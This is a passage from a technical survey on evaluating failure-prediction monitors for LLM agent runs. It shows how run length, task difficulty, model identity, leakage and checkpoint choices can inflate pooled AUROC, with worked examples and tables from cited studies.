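Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses run length as an explicit input. Of its 48 features, 43 describe how the model's confidence in its tokens changed between steps, how stable it was, and what it was at the first and last steps. The other five describe the structure of the run: the number of steps divided by ten, the token counts of the first and last steps, and the mean and standard deviation of tokens per step. Zhang and colleagues include these five as proxies for task complexity and the agent's efficiency. If the step-count feature has weight $w$ in the method's logistic regression, ten extra steps multiply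 the predicted odds of success by $e^w$, with the other features held fixed.

The structural features predict failure fairly well on their own. On 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, they reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Some of this predictive power may come from the features indicating which benchmark a run belongs to, since success rates differ between benchmarks.

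Removing the five features barely mattered, as the other 43 reached 0.842. Length may add little to a good description of the model's confidence, or the other features may already carry the same information. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because several of those features use an entropy that rises with the number of tokens in a step. For $n$ equally confident tokens, this entropy equals $\log n$, which is 3.0 for 20 tokens and 5.3 for 200.

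### When the labels depend on length

Length can also distort an evaluation through the success labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed this for single answers to factual questions. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four language models and four datasets, and graded the answers in seven ways.

One common grading method, ROUGE-L F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains the entire reference, but only one of its six words matches, so the F1 is 0.29. With the usual pass mark of 0.5, this correct answer is marked wrong, although "Paris" alone would be marked right.

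An uncertainty score based on the probability of the whole answer also penalises the longer version. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.95, "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 and the full six-word sentence has a probability of 0.74. The sentence therefore gets the higher uncertainty score, and because the grader wrongly rejects it, the score's AUROC rises even though the sentence is correct.

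Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias, meaning that the same property affects both the uncertainty score and the errors in the labels. They first analyse labelling errors that are unrelated to the score once we know whether the answer is truly correct. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are correct, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

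$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(a+b-1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves closer to 0.5, with its distance from 0.5 shrinking by the same factor, so the methods' expected order stays the same as long as $a+b$ exceeds 1.

A mutual bias distorts each method's AUROC differently and can change how the methods rank. The measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to accept wrong answers that have low uncertainty and reject correct answers that have high uncertainty. It is too low if the grader tends to make the opposite errors.

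The experiments included two scores that measured only answer length, one in tokens and one in characters. Both were competitive with the uncertainty methods when the grader compared words or numerical representations of the text, but the length scores ranked last when another language model judged the answers. To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed with people best. Answer length therefore appeared to succeed at least partly because the other graders mislabelled some answers.

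Better labels would not remove the effect of length from agent evaluations in the same way. The hidden tests for a SWE-bench task don't depend on how many steps the agent took, yet failed runs were longer for all 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared. If the labels are correct, an uncertainty score that increases with run length will tend to rank failed runs above successful ones, so its AUROC is correct even if the score contains no information about the errors in a particular run.

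Mutual bias remains possible when a language model labels the runs. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge the question, the reference answer and the agent's final answer, but not the steps. The judge agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked. A judge that reads the whole run is more prone to this bias, because the run's length could influence its verdict. Researchers can check for this by having people relabel a sample of runs and comparing the judge's errors on short and long ones.

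## Why can a pooled metric reward recognising hard tasks?

AUROC averages over pairs of one failed run and one successful run. When a study pools runs from many tasks, the two runs in almost every pair come from different tasks. A score can order such a pair correctly by giving the harder task the higher uncertainty, without any information about what happened in either run.

### Splitting the pairs

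We can count the pairs for the run-blind forecast in the Django example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, which gives 0.1 to every run of django-10914 (solved nine times out of ten) and 0.9 to every run of django-10973 (solved once). The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Order given by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 81 | Correct |
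| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 | Wrong |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 | Tied |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 | Tied |

The 81 correct pairs count 1 each and the 18 ties count one half each, so AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

The same split works for any set of runs. Let a unit be one model attempting one task, with $P_u$ failed and $N_u$ successful runs in unit $u$ and totals of $P$ and $N$. Let $h_{ij}$ be the credit that AUROC gives for failed run $i$ and successful run $j$: 1, one half or 0. Then

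$$A_{\text{pool}}=\frac{1}{PN}\Big(\sum_{\text{same unit}}h_{ij}+\sum_{\text{different units}}h_{ij}\Big).$$

The first sum contains $\sum_u P_uN_u$ pairs, and the second contains the rest. Writing each sum as its number of pairs times its average gives

$$A_{\text{pool}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},\qquad w=\frac{\sum_u P_uN_u}{PN}.$$

$A_{\text{within}}$ is the within-task AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful run by the same model on the same task. Only mixed tasks, which the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, contribute to it. $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the same chance when the two runs come from different units. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.50 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, so the formula gives 0.90.

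The weight $w$ shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a benchmark has $K$ tasks, half like django-10914 and half like django-10973. Each task adds nine same-task pairs, but the total number of pairs is $25K^2$, so $w$ is $0.36/K$. With 500 tasks, $w$ is about 0.0007. The forecast still has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but almost all of that score now comes from comparing different tasks.

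Now take a score with the opposite strengths, which ranks every failed run above every successful run of the same task but shifts all of a task's scores by the same large random number. Its within-task AUROC is 1. The random numbers decide the order across tasks, so with 500 tasks we would expect a pooled AUROC of about 0.50. Pooled AUROC would therefore rank a forecast that ignores the run far above this score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling test sets of unequal difficulty can cause such reversals, and averages the AUROCs of the separate sets instead.

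Pooled AUROC can still reward information about the run when $w$ is small. A detector that scored every failed run 1 and every successful run 0 would rank both kinds of pair correctly. But a high $A_{\text{cross}}$ can come from recognising hard tasks, bad runs or both, and pooled AUROC doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The difference also shows up in single answers, without any agent. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of token certainty on five language models answering mathematics and science questions. In all twenty combinations of measure and model, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

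### One run per task

Public results for agent benchmarks often contain only one run of each task by each model. Each unit then has either one success or one failure, so $P_uN_u$ is zero for every unit and $w$ is zero. Pooled AUROC therefore consists entirely of comparisons between units.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examines this using one model's attempts at mathematics problems. Suppose each attempt at problem $c$ succeeds with probability $p_c$, independently of the other attempts. A question-only score depends only on the problem, so it is the same for every attempt at that problem, and its AUROC within a problem is exactly one half. With one attempt per problem, AUROC compares only attempts at different problems, and ranking the problems by $p_c$ gives the best AUROC that a question-only score can reach.

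The AUROC that difficulty alone can give depends on how much $p_c$ varies. If half the problems have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, difficulty alone gives an AUROC of 0.90. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it gives 0.99, and if every problem has the same probability it gives 0.50. One attempt per problem isn't enough to estimate these probabilities, so a researcher who has only the AUROC can't rule out that difficulty produced it.

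Bulut describes two ways to address this. Researchers can collect many attempts per problem and compute the within-problem AUROC directly. If they have only one attempt per problem, they can build an explicit question-only baseline and test whether the score improves on it.

When a task is run several times, a researcher may score each run by the failure rate of the task's other runs, so that its own outcome doesn't affect its score. On django-10914, the one failed run then gets an uncertainty of 0, because the other nine runs succeeded, while each successful run gets 1/9, so the failed run looks the safest of the ten. The same thing happens on django-10973, so within-task AUROC is exactly 0, and pooled AUROC over the twenty runs falls from 0.90 to 0.81. The zero is an artefact of the calculation, and to avoid it, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues leave the run out when they compute pooled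 AUROC but use the plain task average within tasks.

### Predictors that never see the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues assembled four collections of repeated runs to measure how much difficulty contributes in practice. The SWE-agent collection contains coding runs by three Llama-3 models, and 83% of the runs failed. The SWE-rebench runs come from OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B, on tasks from 1,823 code repositories. LiveClawBench covers ten domains and 17 models. In Latent Programming Horizons, two open models each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times, and researchers can also read the models' internal activations.

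| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed units | Same-unit share of pairs, $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 34.8% | not given |

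Wherever the table gives a share, more than 99.9% of the pairs come from different units. On SWE-rebench, 38,576 of about 1.1 billion pairs come from the same unit. If a monitor's within-task AUROC there rose from 0.50 to 1 while its ranking of different tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.00002.

The share of mixed units is a poor measure of how erratic a model is, because it also depends on the number of runs. If a model solves a task with probability $q$, the chance of seeing both outcomes in $r$ runs is $1-q^r-(1-q)^r$. For $q=0.1$, this is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten. LiveClawBench has about three runs per unit and Latent Programming Horizons has ten, which may explain much of the gap between their shares of mixed units.

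Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then scored the runs with predictors that don't take the run itself as input. Their difficulty oracle gives each run the failure rate of the other runs in its unit. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, while the AUROCs reported for published monitors that do use the run are typically between 0.85 and 0.94. For the within-task comparison, each run instead gets the failure rate of all runs in its unit, and the oracle's AUROC is 0.50.

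The oracle needs the outcomes of earlier runs by the same model on the same task, so an operator can use it when a task recurs but not on a new task. On LiveClawBench, the failure rate of the other runs gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, even though each unit had only about two other runs.

Some weaker predictors need no such history. LiveClawBench sorts its tasks into three difficulty tiers, on which agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of runs. A predictor given only the tier and the domain had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, 0.134 higher than a predictor trained on the run itself. A predictor given only the model's identity scored 0.568, and adding the model to the tier and domain raised the AUROC only from 0.826 to 0.845. Differences between tasks therefore mattered much more in this collection than differences between models, even though it included 17 models.

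The text of a bug report is less informative. A predictor that used word counts from the report and the repository's name scored about 0.60 on tasks it had not seen in training. EarlyEval, a published monitor, scored higher on SWE-rebench with the forecast it makes before the agent's first action.

| Predictor | Collection | Pooled AUROC | Can an operator use it on a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
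| Failure rate of the unit's other runs | SWE-agent | 0.945 | No |
| Difficulty tier and domain | LiveClawBench | 0.826 | Yes, once someone has labelled the task |
| Model identity | LiveClawBench | 0.568 | Yes, if the model has a track record |
| Tier, domain and model | LiveClawBench | 0.845 | Yes, on the same two conditions |
| Issue text and repository | SWE-agent | 0.598 | Yes |
| Issue text and repository | SWE-rebench | 0.616 | Yes |
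| EarlyEval before the first action | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | Yes |

None of these predictors can identify which run of a task to stop. All but the first give every run of a unit the same score, and the first differs between runs only because it leaves out the outcome of the run being scored. If a monitor in another study has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, it does better than the word-count predictor (0.60) but worse than the oracle (0.945), so it may have learned about the run, or more about the task than the bug report contains.

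Three of the four collections consist of coding tasks, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated the check on 10,832 runs from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, which had an average of four runs per unit. Same-unit pairs made up 0.02% to 0.16% of all pairs. Ranking runs by the observed failure rate of their unit gave AUROCs from 0.941 to 0.976 across the four domains.

Those figures are too high because each unit's failure rate includes the outcome of the run being scored. With four runs per unit, the effect is large. If every run were a fair coin flip and all tasks were equally hard, the same calculation on a large sample would give an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.50 if the scored run were left out. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues left out the scored run on τ²-Bench, in 18 groups of runs that shared a domain, a model and an agent configuration. The median AUROC fell from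 0.954 to 0.855, with a range of 0.752 to 0.901. Three other runs give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so using the true failure rates could probably raise the AUROC above 0.855.

### Forecasts made before the run

The difficulty of a new coding task is fairly predictable from a description of it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, start from a model that psychologists use for exams. Agent $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and

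$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}} .$$

They estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty from past results, then train a linear regression to predict a task's difficulty from its features. The features include a language model's ratings of the task, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. For a new task, they combine the predicted difficulty with the agent's estimated ability.

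On SWE-bench Verified tasks that the regression had not seen, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.841. However, the regression's inputs included the reference solution and the hidden tests, which are not available when a real bug report arrives. With ratings based on the problem statement alone, AUROC was 0.786, which an operator could hope to reproduce for an agent with a track record. The full method's AUROC was between 0.763 and 0.792 on three other benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues forecast results on a benchmark entirely absent from the training data, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.74.

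Agents make weaker forecasts. On the 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, estimates made before the work began had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the same models reviewed the finished patch, the AUROCs were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The confidence intervals are too wide to show that the earlier forecasts were better, but there is no sign that seeing the patch helped.

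These numbers are not comparable to the 0.763 that Ge and colleagues obtained on SWE-bench Pro. Kaddour and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each model, so a forecast that uses no information about the tasks scores 0.50. Ge and colleagues pooled runs by many agents, and predicting each agent's average success rate for every task scored 0.656 on that benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified the same baseline scored 0.718, more than half the way from chance to 0.841.

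### Pooling several models

This baseline works because pooling models creates the same problem as pooling tasks in the Django example. If one model succeeds 90% of the time on every task and another succeeds 10% of the time, a score based only on which model was used has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it contains no information about the task or the run.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, derive the general result. Suppose that agent $a$ succeeded on task $t$, agent $a'$ failed on task $t'$, and $\hat\beta$ is the predicted difficulty. Leaving ties aside, the exam model orders the two runs correctly with probability

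$$\text{AUROC}=P(\theta_a-\hat\beta_t>\theta_{a'}-\hat\beta_{t'}).$$

If the predictor assigns the same difficulty to every task, the two difficulties cancel, leaving $P(\theta_a>\theta_{a'})$. This is the probability that the successful agent is the more able of the two, and it exceeds one half whenever more able agents succeed more often.

They tried this on results from 497 agents and 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks:

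| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Estimate fitted to the actual results | 0.937 |
| Average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
| One constant for all tasks | 0.715 |
| Fitted estimates, shuffled between tasks | 0.610 |

The benchmark average achieves 70% of the fitted estimates' improvement over chance, although it can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Shuffled difficulties do worse than a constant because they disrupt the ordering by ability. Krsteski and Meyer therefore judge difficulty forecasts by rank correlation within each benchmark, which leaves out the agents. Their best predictor reached a modest 0.399 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.225 for unseen benchmarks.

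Holding the task fixed doesn't solve the problem if the models still differ. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) collected one run per task from each of seven models on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 494,109 pairs of runs, 99.66% came from different tasks. They tested two scores that use no information from the run itself on the runs still going after 20 steps: the share of 16 other models that failed the task, and the running model's overall failure rate.

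| Run-blind score | Pooled AUROC | AUROC with only the task fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of 16 other models on the task | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Overall failure rate of the running model | 0.567 | 0.724 |

In the right-hand column, the failed and the successful run are attempts at the same task by different models. The weaker model produced the failure in 72.4% of these pairs, so knowing only which model ran gives an AUROC of 0.724. With 23 models of more varied ability, model identity alone gave 0.82. Predictors that read the run reached only 0.60 to 0.61 on the seven-model pairs. Without a check on model identity, that result could be mistaken for a modest ability to recognise bad runs.

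### Adjusting for difficulty as a covariate

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. PSA, a blood protein used to screen for prostate cancer, rises with age. Men with the disease tend to be older than men without it, so part of the test's apparent accuracy comes from telling older men from younger ones. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) compares patients only with healthy people of the same age.

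An ROC curve plots the share of cases that a test detects against its false-alarm rate $t$. If $\text{ROC}_Z(t)$ is the curve among people with covariate value $Z$, the adjusted curve is

$$\text{AROC}(t)=\int \text{ROC}_Z(t)\,dP_{\text{cases}}(Z),$$

the average of the separate curves, weighted by how common each value of $Z$ is among the cases. As Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, explain, the area under it is the chance that a random case scores higher than a control with the same covariate value. If the cases are failed runs and $Z$ is the unit, this is a within-task AUROC.

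Janes and Pepe's formula weights each unit by its number of failures, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight it by its number of success-failure pairs. A task with nine failures and one success has 9 pairs, and a task with five of each has 25. Weighting by failures gives the first task 64% of the two tasks' combined weight, and weighting by pairs gives it 26%. The choice can matter when a score works better on hard tasks than on moderate ones. Either way, tasks that the model always solves or always fails drop out.

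A pooled curve assumes that an operator applies one threshold to every run. In the Django example, an operator who stops every run with an uncertainty above 0.5 stops one of the ten successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. But the rate is 0% on django-10914 and 100% on django-10973, where the operator stops every run, including the only one that would have succeeded. The adjusted curve instead assumes a separate threshold for each covariate value, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is the same for all values.

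Pooling can also make a score look worse than it is. Janes and colleagues simulated a marker that worked equally well at two medical centres but gave higher readings at one. When 83% of the patients at that centre were cases, compared with 36% at the other, the pooled curve was too high. When half the patients at each centre were cases, it was too low, because the difference in readings acted as noise. An agent's token entropy might look worse for the same reason if it were higher in one programming language than in another but the tasks were no harder.

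Researchers may need to adjust for more than the task when they score every step of a run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) notes that an agent's confidence at a step can be high because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well or because the run is nearly over. Pooled AUROC over steps mixes all three. Hathidara also computes a between-task AUROC from each task's average confidence, a within-task AUROC, and a depth-matched version that compares attempts at the same task only at the same step number.

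With one run per task, none of these within-task measures is available, so the remaining option from Bulut is to test whether a score improves on a difficulty baseline. Janes and Pepe caution that this measures something different. In one of their examples, two normally distributed variables, $Y$ and $Z$, have a correlation of 0.9, and each separates cases from controls by 1.5 standard deviations. Here $Y$ can stand for an uncertainty score and $Z$ for task difficulty. Each alone has an AUROC of about 0.856, and the best combination of the two reaches 0.862, so the score appears to add almost nothing. Among runs of equal difficulty, however, the score's AUROC is about 0.60.

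A small gain in pooled AUROC can thus hide a weak but real signal about the run. Shi and Assunção count a gain as equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lies between −0.02 and +0.02, and with enough data the score in this example would meet that criterion. They also compared runs of the same task to test whether the score adds information beyond the identity of the model.

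## What information may a trivial baseline use?

Researchers can test whether an uncertainty score adds information beyond trajectory length and task difficulty by comparing it with a baseline that predicts failure from those two alone. The result depends on what information the baseline may use. The score can easily beat a baseline that has too little information, but it may be unable to beat one that uses information from after the point of prediction.

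Machine-learning researchers call the use of such information "leakage". *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) follows Kaufman and colleagues in defining it as giving a predictor information about the outcome that it could not legitimately have had when the prediction was due. For agents, we must therefore first fix when the prediction is made, then compute both the score and the baseline only from what is known by then.

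### When each input becomes known

| Input | Known | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Task category | Before the run | Someone has labelled the task without using the outcomes |
| Task text | Before the run | None |
| Model identity | Before the run | The model has a track record |
| Past success on the task | Before the run | The same model has already finished runs of this task |
| Steps so far | During the run | None |
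| Tokens so far | During the run | The software counts them |
| Cost so far | During the run | The operator knows the prices |
| Realized length or total cost | After the run | The run has ended |

A baseline can combine several inputs. For mathematics problems, Bulut combines a human difficulty rating, the topic, the identity of the model and five simple counts from the problem's text, such as the number of characters and the number of equations. For coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use a length baseline that combines the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns.

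Whether a baseline may use a category depends on how the category was assigned. LiveClawBench assigned its own difficulty tiers, so they are available before any agent attempts a task. If it had sorted the tasks by how often the tested agents failed, the tiers would contain the outcomes that the baseline is supposed to predict.

When a study pools several models, the baseline should include model identity, because a score computed from the run can often reflect which model produced it. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the agent using Claude 3 Opus began editing at the start of every task, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9.5. A score based on this difference could separate a weak agent from a strong one without detecting any mistakes.

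A run's token use so far differs from the average token use for a task, which can only be calculated from finished runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated these averages from all the recorded runs when they simulated how an operator might divide a token budget between tasks. They note that an operator could not calculate them for new tasks.

### The final length of a run

A live monitor must evaluate a run before it ends, so it cannot use the run's final length. The final length also often reveals part of the outcome, since many failed runs end only when they exhaust their budget.

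Lin and colleagues measured how much a baseline improves when it uses a run's realized length. They gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B 300 questions from HotpotQA, with up to six steps for each. At each step, the agent either looked up an article by its title or gave a final answer. It also stated its probability of success at every step, so each step serves as a checkpoint for comparing the forecast with the outcome. The runs produced 954 checkpoints. The agent answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, counting 12 runs that never gave an answer as failures.

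Two thirds of the runs ended after exactly three steps, and 77.1% of these succeeded. Only 13.3% of the runs that reached the sixth step did. Lin and colleagues report how many runs reached each step and how many of those succeeded, and the last two columns below follow by subtraction:

| Step | Runs that reach it | Success rate of these runs | Runs that end there | Success rate of these runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
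| 1 | 300 | 66% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 299 | 66% | 43 | 53% |
| 3 | 256 | 68% | 201 | 77% |
| 4 | 55 | 35% | 26 | 42% |
| 5 | 29 | 28% | 14 | 43% |
| 6 | 15 | 13% | 15 | 13% |

At the first step, a step-count baseline has to give all 300 runs the same forecast, about 66%. A baseline given each run's final length can, at that step, forecast 77% for the runs that will end at step 3 and 13% for those that will reach step 6.

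Lin and colleagues fitted both kinds of logistic regression. The step-count baseline had an AUROC of 0.562 and a Brier score of 0.228. With the realized length, AUROC rose to 0.645 and the Brier score improved to 0.204. A constant forecast equal to the average success rate over all checkpoints would have a Brier score of 0.234. The version with realized length improved on that constant by about 0.030, five times the step-count baseline's improvement of about 0.006.

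A run's realized length can reveal almost completely whether it succeeded. Lin and colleagues also tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with a budget of 50 steps. Successful runs tended to finish early, and failed runs tended to continue towards the limit. For an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, the step-count baseline had an AUROC of 0.768. Knowing the realized length added 0.217 on average, which brings the AUROC close to 1, a level no live monitor could be expected to match.

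A baseline may use realized length once the run is over. For example, someone deciding which finished patches to send to a human reviewer knows how many steps each run took. An uncertainty score may then use the whole run, as Zhang and colleagues' Holistic Trajectory Calibration does when it includes the step count and the model's confidence at the last step. The baseline should therefore include realized length, because otherwise the score could outperform the baseline merely by using the step count, which anyone can read from the log.

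### Checkpoints at a fraction of the run

Realized length can also leak through the choice of checkpoint. Some researchers report how well a monitor predicts failure after 25% of a run. They can only find that point once they know the run's total length, since it falls at step 5 of a 20-step run and step 25 of a 100-step run.

Suppose a monitor only counts the steps it has received. At the 25% checkpoint, its count is a quarter of the run's realized length, so it ranks runs exactly as realized length would. At a fixed step, every run has the same count, so the AUROC is 0.50.

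*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of failure made partway through a run. Its monitor, Automata, reduces each step to a type of action, such as searching or editing, and records which types follow which. A classifier then predicts failure from features such as how often the agent used each type of action, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred. On runs by SWE-agent, AUROC was 0.656 after 25% of the run, 0.726 after 50% and 0.773 at the end.

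Cho and colleagues checked whether their features were only a proxy for length. On complete runs, length alone had an AUROC of 0.659, while the structural features reached 0.790 with or without length. The features therefore contain information beyond length, but the lack of improvement from adding length doesn't show that they are independent of it. In a separate analysis of 14 structural features, run length belonged to a group of highly correlated features that also included the variety of transitions between actions and how often patterns recurred.

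Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata and tested the checkpoints directly. Their version reached 0.806 on complete runs, close to the 0.799 that Cho and colleagues give in their main results. The early results on SWE-agent were:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| First 25% of the run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar to what the 25% checkpoint covers | 0.566 |
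| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Final length alone | 0.614 |

Moving from the 25% checkpoint to a fixed turn removed about half of the monitor's advantage over chance. Some of this loss may have occurred because a 25% checkpoint covers more steps of long runs. However, final length alone predicts failure nearly as well as the monitor did at 25%, so the leak of final length is large enough to explain the difference.

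Grouping checkpoints by fraction of the realized length also changes which runs a result describes. In the HotpotQA experiment, a three-step run is a third complete after its first step, so only the 55 runs with at least four steps have a checkpoint in the first quarter. Of those runs, 35% succeeded, compared with 66% of all runs. This difference is enough to make the agent look overconfident in the first quarter, even though it was underconfident at step 1.

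Using a fraction of the step budget avoids both problems because the budget is known in advance. A baseline may also use the lengths of past runs. When Cho and colleagues simulated a live version of Automata, they kept it silent for 10% of the average length of the training runs, which an operator can calculate before a new run starts.

### Runs that have already ended

Fixed checkpoints have a different weakness, known as survivor selection, because a late checkpoint includes only the runs that are still going. In the HotpotQA experiment, 245 of the 300 runs had ended before the fourth step, and the remaining 55 were much less likely to succeed. Of the 80,036 SWE-agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, 77,951 were available at turn 5, 63,657 at turn 10 and 35,554 at turn 20.

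If a monitor's AUROC rises between turns 10 and 20, the monitor may have more evidence, or the runs still going at turn 20 may be easier to rank. A run-blind predictor's forecasts never change during a run, but its AUROC can still differ between the two turns because the set of remaining runs changes.

The remedy is to score the same runs at every checkpoint. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns and compared predictions at different points up to the tenth. Within-task AUROC still rose over these turns, so the loss of short runs can't explain the increase. But an operator at turn 1 doesn't know which runs will reach turn 10, so the accuracy to expect at turn 1 has to be estimated from all the runs, including those that end early.

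Memory limits can cause a related problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could read a model's internal activations only for runs of up to 16,000 tokens. They excluded longer runs instead of shortening them, because the amount kept would have depended on the run's final length. This reduced the number of mixed tasks from 203 to 142 for one of the two models, and the results describe only the shorter runs.

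Long runs also get more weight when every step is a checkpoint. The Llama agent in ALFWorld succeeded in 31.7% of its runs, but only 11.0% of the checkpoints came from successful runs. A constant forecast of 31.7% would match the average success rate over runs but be far too high over checkpoints. Lin and colleagues calculate calibration error twice, once with checkpoints weighted equally and once with runs weighted equally.

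A score can affect which checkpoints exist. If an operator already uses it to stop doubtful runs, the later checkpoints come only from runs whose scores were good enough to continue. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off such interventions during the evaluation or correcting for the selection.

### Fitting the baseline and the score

A step-count baseline uses a logistic regression fitted to outcomes, so its forecasts match the success rates in the training runs. An agent's stated confidence has not been fitted in this way, so comparing their calibration favours the baseline.

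Lin and colleagues therefore also corrected the agent's forecasts with isotonic regression. This method replaces each stated probability with an observed success rate, while ensuring that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose the agent states probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% for three equally large groups of runs, and these groups succeed 40%, 60% and 50% of the time. The last two rates are out of order, so the method merges those groups and assigns 55% to both. Merging can create ties, but the method never reverses the order of two runs.

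The correction has to be fitted on different runs from those it is tested on. Lin and colleagues split the runs in two, fitted the correction on each half and applied it to the other. They kept all checkpoints of a run in the same half because they share one outcome.

When a dataset contains repeated runs, all runs of a task must also stay on the same side of the training/test split, as they do in the studies by Bulut and by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. If seven of the ten runs of django-10914 were in the training data and three in the test data, a predictor that recognised the bug report from its wording could learn that the model usually solves this task. It would then be using past success on the task, even if the researchers described it as a text baseline. An operator whose tasks recur may want such a predictor, but its result is weak evidence of how well it would predict success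 on new tasks.

Fitting also adds uncertainty to the results. Researchers often estimate it with a bootstrap, in which they draw 300 runs at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this thousands of times. If they only redraw existing predictions, they ignore that fitting to different runs would have produced a different baseline. Lin and colleagues therefore refitted the baselines and the correction in every repetition, and kept all copies of a run in the same half of the split.

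| Forecast on HotpotQA | ECE | 95% interval without refitting | 95% interval with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated probability | 0.125 | 0.102–0.165 | 0.102–0.165 |
| Stated probability after correction | 0.028 | 0.018–0.076 | 0.017–0.133 |
| Step-count baseline | 0.046 | 0.038–0.083 | 0.025–0.127 |

Without the correction, the baseline looks much better calibrated than the agent. The correction reverses the order, but the intervals overlap so much that neither forecast has a clear advantage. When Lin and colleagues refitted, the intervals for the two fitted forecasts became roughly twice as wide, while the interval for the unfitted one did not change. The uncorrected agent's disadvantage in ECE seemed established without refitting, but with refitting the interval for the difference included zero. The intervals from refitting may be slightly too wide, because each redrawn sample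 contains only about 63% of the distinct runs and so provides less varied training data.

### Past success on the same task

The success rate of even a few other attempts at the same problem can be a strong baseline. Bulut used it to rank 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to mathematics problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Within a task, however, leaving out the current run produces a backwards ranking, as it did for the Django runs. Three runs are enough to show why:

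| Run | Outcome | Outcomes of the other two runs | Uncertainty (their failure rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | One success, one failure | 50% |
| B | Success | One success, one failure | 50% |
| C | Failure | Two successes | 0% |

The failed run gets the lowest uncertainty because it is the only run whose own failure doesn't count against it. Bulut gives the general result. If $S$ of a task's $k$ runs succeed, the success rate of the other runs is

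$$\frac{S-1}{k-1}\ \text{for a successful run and}\quad \frac{S}{k-1}\ \text{for a failed run.}$$

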